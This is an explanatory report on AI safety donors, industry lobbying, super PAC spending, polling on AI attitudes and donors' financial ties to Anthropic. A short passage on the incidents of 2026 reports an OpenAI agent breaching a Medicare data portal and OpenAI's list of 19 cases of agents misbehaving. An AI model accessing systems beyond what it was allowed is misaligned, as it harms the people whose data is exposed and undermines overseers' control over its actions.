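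Both sides relied on educating Congress. Craig Albright, the chief lobbyist of a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said Congress wanted to be educated and called this "the primary thing that we do". Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the safety group's lobbying arm, said lobbyists build trust with staff by offering to answer technical questions without asking for a vote on a bill. Some of this work may not count as lobbying in official filings, so the reported sums probably understate the effort on both sides.

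### Grants for journalism

The same Associated Press article quoted Max Tegmark on how hard it is for academics to counterbalance industry lobbying. It described him as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but did not mention that he is also president of the Future of Life Institute. The Associated Press disclosed in a note at the end that it receives money from the Omidyar Network for its AI coverage.

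The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is the main recipient of AI safety money in journalism. It had received about $26 million by autumn 2026, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Tallinn, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Its year-long fellowship consists of three months of training in AI and reporting, then nine months in a newsroom. The center's *Fellowship* lists CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review among past hosts.

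In October 2026 the centre pledged to spend $10 million on journalism by the end of 2027, including direct grants to newsrooms, according to Tani (2026) in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. Over the previous four years it had committed about $400,000 in grants, none larger than $20,000. New grants will usually be between $50,000 and $500,000.

*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the American public broadcaster NPR received the first two grants, $480,000 for a video podcast called *Machine Gods* and $250,000 for a desk covering power and influence. The centre's director, Cillian Crosson, said two firewalls protect the journalism, one between the donors and the centre's work and the other between the centre and the newsrooms it funds. The centre names donors who give more than $10,000, lets fellows control their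 own reporting, and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Kevin Roose, one of the podcast's hosts, said the centre had not interfered when his co-host worked with it before.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, has been a source for several of the fellows. In a Manifund note, he wrote that their articles usually contain fewer errors than others he has seen, and that the fellows often ask critical questions about the limits of his work. He was recommending a $10,000 grant to the centre at the time, so he was not neutral.

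These safeguards make it harder for a donor to interfere with a story, but they do not address the donor's influence over which subjects reporters are hired to cover. Paying for more AI journalists will produce more AI coverage, probably including more about catastrophic risk, even if donors never interfere with a story. The centre's priorities include investigating how AI companies and aligned political groups influence American politics. Readers would have better evidence of the centre's independence if it also funded investigations of Coefficient Giving and Tallinn.

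AI companies also pay for journalism programmes. OpenAI has added $10 million, half in cash and half in credits for its products, to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The credits give OpenAI a commercial benefit that Tarbell's donors do not get, because newsrooms that build tools on its products may become paying customers.

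### Election money from AI companies

In 2026 the biggest new source of political money for AI policy was the industry itself. Two networks of super PACs supported opposing policies.

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, advocates light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

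AI companies, their executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Stan reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. The totals differ partly because groups keep some money in reserve and partly because the larger one includes nonprofits that do not disclose their donors.

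Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gave a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target but did not get a winner who opposed regulation.

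Both networks spent less aggressively after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts suggested that AI had become too unpopular. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in November. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost.

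Public First's goals overlap with those of the AI safety donors, but Anthropic's contributions are corporate money. Anthropic sells AI models, and rules on safety testing or liability affect its costs and those of its competitors. Molly White, a researcher who tracks political spending by technology companies, sees the contest as two competitors each trying to shape the rules in its own favor (*I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*). That may be too cynical about Anthropic, whose founders worried about AI risk before they had a company to protect, but the company still has a commercial interest in the rules, however sincere its founders are.

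Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that it does not spend the money on elections. The grant could still increase the network's election spending, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for policy work and spend more of its other donations on candidates.

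## Whether the money changed policy and public opinion

Several ideas from groups funded by AI safety donors entered federal policy in 2023, but the most important one was no longer in force by early 2025. Critics think the donors had much more influence than this. Some argue that they shifted Washington's attention to catastrophic risk and away from the harms AI already causes. President Trump's allies argue that the donors' money created the American public's distrust of AI. The claim about Washington is partly right for 2023, but polling gives little support to the claim about the public.

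### What funded groups asked for and what they got

President Biden's October 2023 executive order, for which RAND staff had supplied text, was the clearest success. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. According to *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026), his administration then published an AI Action Plan that dismantled many rules on AI research, and in December 2025 he signed an order weakening state safeguards.

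Congress has not passed the other main requests, but Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members had put forward by 4 December 2026. Together, these proposals contain versions of most of what funded groups wanted in 2023.

| Request | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the government on safety tests | RAND staff, who helped draft the order | Trump revoked the order |
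| A licensing regime | Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny of RAND, and the Center for AI Policy | Not law; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release |
| Liability for severe harms | Center for AI Policy | Not law; the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Power to stop dangerous projects | Center for AI Policy | Not law; all three proposals would let the government block dangerous models |

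The third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious because it would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, but it is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

Licensing had lost momentum by the spring of 2024. Politico reported that IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign, joined by Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. They presented AI as a business opportunity and warned that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House AI task force, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, but a year later he wanted to know exactly what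 harm a law would prevent.

The campaign followed the rapid growth of AI lobbying in 2023, and more companies soon joined in. Axios (2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator visited lawmakers' offices more often after the Senate published a report on AI in May 2024.

AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026). That is more than 13 times what companies would have spent on it in 2023 if AI had accounted for 1% of their lobbying.

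### Access, timing and cause

Open Philanthropy's gift to RAND in April 2023, RAND's Senate testimony and Biden's executive order all came within seven months, but the timing is not enough to show that one led to another. ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue by then. Its release could have led the White House to want an order and RAND to expand its AI work even if neither had affected the other.

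Access has a similar problem, because a donor who wants to influence policy will look for people officials already listen to. Funded experts will therefore tend to have good access whether or not the grant helped. Matheny's White House contacts, for example, came before Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND.

Later events are hard to reconcile with the idea that grants drove federal policy. The major AI safety funders gave at least $566 million in 2025, the same year federal policy moved furthest from what they wanted. An election had changed who ran the executive branch, and research and training could not stop a new president from revoking an earlier executive order. Policy might have moved even further without the grants, but nobody can observe that.

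The industry's apparent victory in 2024 deserves the same caution. Obernolte's remarks came after IBM's visits, but by then almost a year and a half had passed since ChatGPT's release without a catastrophe, which might have calmed legislators anyway. Senator Todd Young told Politico that the more people learned about the models, the more comfortable they were with what the government had already done. His office had a Horizon fellow, though not mainly for AI, so having a funded fellow did not guarantee that a senator would be alarmed about AI.

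The donors' money most plausibly helped officials make policy faster and in more detail. When officials wanted to act in 2023, funded experts had proposals ready, and officials used some of them. This fits Berger's own modest claim about speed. Such influence lasts only while the people in office want the help.

### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Biden's 2023 order had sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy as well as safety tests, which suggests that catastrophic risk had not displaced present harms. Trump revoked those sections along with the safety tests. Congress has since addressed one present harm through the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. None of the three bills on advanced AI has passed.

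Crowding out is still possible, because Congress might have done more about present harms if it had never debated extinction. There is better evidence about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi recorded their hypotheses in advance (preregistration), which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

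Participants in three of the four groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, a second about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

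Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from AI's immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group. The p-values in brackets, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, are the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

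| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven results suggests that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, but the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not reappear in the third study, which was larger but had no British participants. Throughout, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

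These results are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants read five headlines and answered immediately.

The experiments also provide little evidence about Congress. A survey participant can rate every risk highly, but a committee that spends a morning on extinction cannot spend the same morning on software used in hiring. Staff time and witness slots are also limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

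A researcher could test the claim about Congress by classifying every AI hearing and bill since 2022 by subject, then checking whether work on present harms fell when work on catastrophic risk rose. Without such a count, the most defensible view is that work on catastrophic risk probably displaced some work on present harms in 2023, when legislators had little time and funded experts had a great deal of access to them. This displacement cannot explain much of Congress's inaction since then, because Congress has not passed the catastrophic risk bills either.

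### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In a November 2025 post on X, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that Americans had not come to distrust AI on their own (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Relying on Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion estimate, he said donors' "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

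Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and believed technology had greatly improved human life. It responded to the charge of hostility to technology but did not explain what caused the gap between the two countries.

Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development* (2022) reports answers to the same survey question from late 2021, before ChatGPT, the FTX Future Fund and the lobbying of 2023. It found that 78% of people in China and 35% in the United States saw more benefits than drawbacks. If the later spending had turned Americans against AI, this gap should have widened, but it was 43 percentage points then and 44 in the figures Sacks cited, and both countries had become slightly more positive. Open Philanthropy was already funding AI safety in 2021, however, so the earlier survey does not measure opinion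 before any donor spending.

The Chinese figure is also less reliable than it looks. Ipsos warned that its sample there was more urban, more educated or richer than the general population.

The United States is not unusual among rich countries either. In the 2021 survey, France (31%), Canada (32%) and the Netherlands (33%) were all slightly less positive. Sacks himself told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that optimism about AI was much lower in "Western countries", Bove reported. A 2026 Gallup survey found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Worry was greatest in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Donors who focused on Washington are unlikely to have caused a pattern found across much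 of the rich world.

Distrust of government might explain more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%. People who don't expect anyone to control a powerful technology have reason to be nervous about it, whatever they have heard about extinction.

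### What Americans worry about

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". Polling mostly supports him. In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that concern among young adults had kept rising.

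People also object to AI data centres. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 65% opposed having one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports another poll, in which 29% named electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses.

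A YouGov survey about technology in general, rather than AI specifically, found that 84% of respondents were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that campaigners' warnings of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. The public has not adopted the safety groups' expectation of rapid progress either. In a comparison of forecasts described by Stanford HAI, the public and AI experts usually disagreed about future capabilities, and the public expected slower progress in 71% of those disagreements.

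The best evidence for Sacks is that fear of extinction is now widespread and has grown. YouGov found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March 2025, while other worries had risen only slightly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" do so, which is easier to agree with than a prediction that it will. Still, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that warnings can raise this fear, and donors paid for some of the warnings. The donors may well have made extinction a more familiar idea without causing the wider distrust of AI.

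### The incidents and attacks of 2026

In 2026, AI systems gave people new reasons to worry that did not depend on donor funding. Hugging Face was hacked in July, and in September the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI’s Medicare breach* (2026). Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October.

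But the incidents came too late to explain most of the distrust. Pew's survey ended on 28 June, before the Hugging Face attack and before the Medicare breach became public. It found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser noted that this ratio is more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

Polls on the pace of development also suggest a limited effect. RealClearPolling cites a January Fox News poll in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. In October, after the incidents, 64% said it was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the five-point difference may mean little. The incidents explain the strength of feeling in the autumn better than they explain the trend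 since 2021, which probably owes more to jobs, electricity bills and people's own experience of AI.

The week before the administration's attacks in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. Trump called such fears part of a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. Trump's allies also worked to make Amodei the face of "doomerism", according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*.

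Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and his under secretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous". But the movement's donors don't explain that month's alarm well, because the heads of two leading AI companies can get attention without grants.

The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, wrote that hostility to AI appeared to have grown since the attacks began, and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

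They could still divide the parties. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In late September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Pew and YouGov asked different questions, so the wider gap does not prove that Trump changed Republicans' minds. If Pew repeats its question in 2027, a fall in concern among Republicans alone would be much better evidence that he did.

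## Whether the funders gain financially from AI rules

Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Their shares have grown enormously in value, and a law that made Anthropic more valuable would add to that gain. Some critics conclude that the donors pay for warnings about AI to profit from the rules that follow. If the critics were right, the big AI companies should have welcomed such rules, but they have mostly fought them. Several policies that the donors' grantees support would also probably lower the value of the shares.

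### Ties between the donors and AI companies

| Tie | Financial interest | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30m grant to OpenAI, 2017 | None; it was a gift | No |
| Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board | None from the seat itself | No, he left in 2021 |
| Sam Altman's investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, 2016 | Altman's, in Moskovitz's business | Unclear |
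| Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, 2021 | Yes | Yes, but a nonprofit reportedly now holds a large stake |
| Tallinn's investment in Anthropic, 2021 | Yes | Apparently |
| Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy on Anthropic's board | None, according to Open Philanthropy | No, he left in 2024 |
| Jason Matheny of RAND on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors | None, according to RAND | No, he left in December 2023 |
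| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president | Yes, through her shares | Yes, but he no longer works for the funder |

The OpenAI grant gave Open Philanthropy no shares, but it did bring influence, since Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. He was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and the couple lived with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships on its page about the grant. The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic with several colleagues.

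Karnofsky's marriage created a more serious conflict of interest than any of the board seats. For several years he helped direct Open Philanthropy's work on AI while his wife was president of Anthropic and owned part of it. Pollard valued the founders' charitable pledge at $112 billion, which implies that each founder holds about $20 billion on average and would keep about $4 billion of it. According to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. He therefore has a direct interest in the company but no longer helps decide who gets Open Philanthropy's grants.

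Other staff have made the same move. A reader of one such announcement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, commented that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. The reader argued that this is why society prefers to keep people with extreme conflicts of interest out of powerful positions.

Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic is the largest known financial interest among the donors, but its size is uncertain. He took part in a $124 million investment round in 2021. Longterm Wiki's page *Dustin Moskovitz* says he and Cari Tuna moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Bass (2026), a critic who has called for a congressional investigation of Anthropic, identifies the vehicle as the Good Ventures Foundation and puts the stake at more than $7.7 billion by September 2026.

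Bass's figure is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025, when $500 million would have bought about 0.8% of it. That stake would be worth about $8 billion at the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June, and about $12.5 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of the November listing. New share issues would have reduced these amounts somewhat. The stake would also be smaller if the $500 million estimate dates from later in 2025, when Anthropic was worth more.

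Bass also says Anthropic shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* records total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024, before the reported transfer, but doesn't break them down by company. If the other assets have kept their value, a $7.7 billion stake would now be about half the total.

Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among the early investors who could gain from the listing, but the size of his current holding is not public.

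### The capture argument

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Applied to AI safety donors, the argument has four steps:

1. Donors pay for warnings of catastrophe, which persuade legislators to require licences for advanced AI.
2. Complying with a licence costs a small company a larger share of its income than a big one.
3. Start-ups fall behind or never enter the market, so the big companies face less competition.
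4. Shares in the big companies rise, and the donors who own them gain.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the case for the first three steps to Politico in 2023. She expected only some companies to be able to cope with a licensing regime, and thought it would entrench existing monopolies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, agreed that limits on who could work on "risky" AI would favour companies that already led the field.

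This version can hold even if everyone is sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists had moral reasons, and the bootleggers benefited because a ban closed their legal competitors. A donor who sincerely fears extinction could likewise help pass a law that mainly enriches OpenAI.

By contrast, Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine told Politico in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that rules aimed at the most advanced models would impose special costs on companies that already had vast resources. He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because they build less dangerous systems and would not have to comply.

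Whether Raji or Levine is right depends on how legislators write the law. Suppose compliance costs every developer $10 million a year. That would be 20% of revenue for a start-up bringing in $50 million, but about 0.02% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $47 billion a year in spring 2026. A universal licence would therefore do what Raji feared. If the law exempts developers below a certain size, the start-up pays nothing and Levine is right, at least until the start-up grows enough to become a serious rival.

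### What the companies did

The United States has not passed an AI licensing law, despite alarm about AI and a detailed proposal that RAND's Jeff Alstott had taken to congressional staff by April 2023. The leading companies did not consistently want such a law. Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", an effect that critics said Anthropic wanted.

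The alarm did help produce narrower bills in the states, which are a better test because companies had to take positions on actual text.

| Bill | Support from AI companies | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Anthropic, cautiously and after amendments; Elon Musk, who owned xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic | Technology trade groups; OpenAI preferred national rules | Became law |
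| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic, after the governor negotiated changes | Trade groups and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz | Became law |

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and they could have been sued over severe harm. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a group that Open Philanthropy funded, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI and Google both campaigned against it, which is evidence against the claim that catastrophic risk rules help the largest developers.

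Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret. It first asked for changes to the bill, including the removal of the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted much of what it asked for, and Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. A company hoping to profit from heavy regulation is unlikely to have asked for a lighter bill. But Anthropic did use its influence to make the bill less burdensome, which is a milder form of what critics complain about.

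Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even a well-funded challenger is exempt from most of them. Anthropic already published a safety policy, and the law obliged its competitors to do something similar, which gave it a small commercial advantage over other large companies rather than over smaller challengers.

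Clark worried in June 2025 that the draft of New York's RAISE Act was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to California's law that December, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to the super PAC network attacking Alex Bores, the law's co-author.

Other technology leaders have not treated alarm about AI as good for business. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have all dismissed or played down the danger of AI taking over, even though their companies were among those with the most to gain from rules that kept small competitors out.

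### What rules would do to the donors' shares

A donor's gain from a rule equals the value of their stake multiplied by the percentage change in the company's value. If the stake is worth $7.7 billion, which is Bass's figure, a rule that made Anthropic 1% more valuable would add $77 million. Coefficient Giving made about $409 million in AI safety grants in 2025, so the rules would have to raise Anthropic's value by more than 5% to cover that one year of grants.

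A profit motive made even less sense in 2021, when Anthropic's whole investment round was worth $124 million and Moskovitz supplied only part of it. Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety since 2015, six years before he bought the shares, and Tallinn had been giving to the cause for even longer. Profit from Anthropic cannot explain why either of them started, though it could affect which policies they favour now.

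Amazon and Google are larger shareholders in Anthropic than the donors, but they did not act as the capture argument predicts. According to Fortune, Amazon put about $8 billion into Anthropic, and its stake was worth roughly $74 billion even at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Google, also a major investor, opposed SB 1047. Both companies have their own AI businesses to protect, so their interests are mixed, but neither has used fear of extinction to try to raise the value of its Anthropic shares.

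Different policies would have very different effects on the value of Anthropic shares. Publishing safety tests costs the company little and may reassure its customers. Strict liability for accidents would probably lower its value, and a long development pause would lower it much more, since investors are paying for future growth. The Future of Life Institute, where Tallinn is a director, organised a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and Tallinn signed it. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. An investor concerned mainly with his Anthropic shares would not want either measure.

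Chip export controls are the critics' best example. Restricting sales of advanced chips to China holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority, would make chips easier for Anthropic to get. Anthropic supports export controls, and Amazon and Microsoft backed the act. National security hawks also want the controls, but in this case the policy the grantees recommend does serve their donors' financial interest.

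Moskovitz could also lose money from AI rules. He made his fortune from shares in Facebook, now Meta, which opposed both licensing and SB 1047. If he still owns Meta shares, rules that hurt the company would reduce their value.

### What the donors did about the conflict

In 2023 Moskovitz told Politico that any returns on his Anthropic investment "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". The reported transfer in 2025 is consistent with that pledge. He and Tuna have given away more than $4 billion (Coacci, 2025, *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*), so it is hard to believe that he supports AI rules to get richer.

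But the pledge still leaves the foundation with a conflict of interest, because it will have more to give if Anthropic's shares rise, including to groups that advise governments on AI and organisations that test Anthropic's models. Charitable motives can be as strong as personal ones, and someone who expects to save thousands of lives with the proceeds has a strong reason to want the share price to rise.

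In October 2026, Coefficient Giving also committed to normally donating any equity it receives from investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a British charity that supplies bed nets. The aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The charity expects no cash from the gift for some time.

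The commitment applies only "going forward", to equity that Coefficient Giving receives from its own investments, so it does not appear to cover the largest existing conflict, the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz bought in 2021. The words "standard practice" and "by default" also allow for exceptions.

Even for new investments, some indirect financial interest would remain. Coefficient Giving has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years and plans to spend billions of dollars on global health. If the charity received $100 million from AI shares, Coefficient Giving could give it $100 million less and spend the money elsewhere. This arrangement is still much better than Coefficient Giving holding the shares itself, because the charity has no role in AI policy and can decide when to sell.

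Good Ventures could go further and remove the conflict of interest by selling its Anthropic shares, which would also protect its grantees from a fall in the share price. Selling was difficult while the company was private, but the shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, and early investors can usually sell within months of a listing. The foundation would give up any further gains, which may be why it has kept the stake, if it has. It could also easily publish the size of its holding.

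### Dependence on AI share prices

Until recently, money for AI safety came mostly from fortunes made outside the AI industry. Since Anthropic's listing, much of the expected growth in this funding depends on the value of AI companies. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, in addition to its founders' pledges. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI.

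Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending 10% of that a year would amount to $37 billion, and she thought annual spending could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster, as TNW reported. Only part of this will go to AI safety, but the field is so small that even a modest share would transform it. A 30% fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of the founders' pledges by about $34 billion, which is 18 times what major funders expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

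Coefficient Giving acknowledged in July that much of the funding it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets" (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*). It is nevertheless expanding the field now, arguing in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. That is reasonable if the new donors appear, but if they don't, some grantees will have grown too large for their income, as Lightcone did when FTX was funding it.

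Berger told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had little idea how much Anthropic's employees would eventually give through his organisation, Coefficient Giving. Smith described it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to be one of two main channels for the new money.

The groups that check Anthropic's work have the most to lose by accepting money from its employees. Anthropic's safety policy recommends review by independent bodies with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision, acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits best placed to do such reviews. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that groups have very different rules on such gifts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous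 abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with on major risk decisions. The research group Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees. Transformer disclosed that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

Bass argues that rules like METR's don't address the real problem, because a foundation holding Anthropic shares can also fund an evaluator. He is right that METR's stated policy does not mention such foundations. But his claim that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll" greatly exaggerates the connection. Anthropic does not control Good Ventures' grants, and a foundation can fund an honest test of a company it partly owns. The evaluator would be more convincing if it refused that money or disclosed the connection in its reports.

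Bass expects the money to create a feedback loop in which a richer Anthropic pays for ever louder warnings, which lead to more rules. Part of this is plausible, since donors with more money will probably spend more on causes they already believe in. But the financial incentive also affects what advocates ask for. A group hoping for gifts of Anthropic shares has little reason to demand a long pause, heavy liability or a ban on superintelligence. It has more reason to recommend safety tests, outside audits and export controls, which Anthropic can tolerate or even benefit from.

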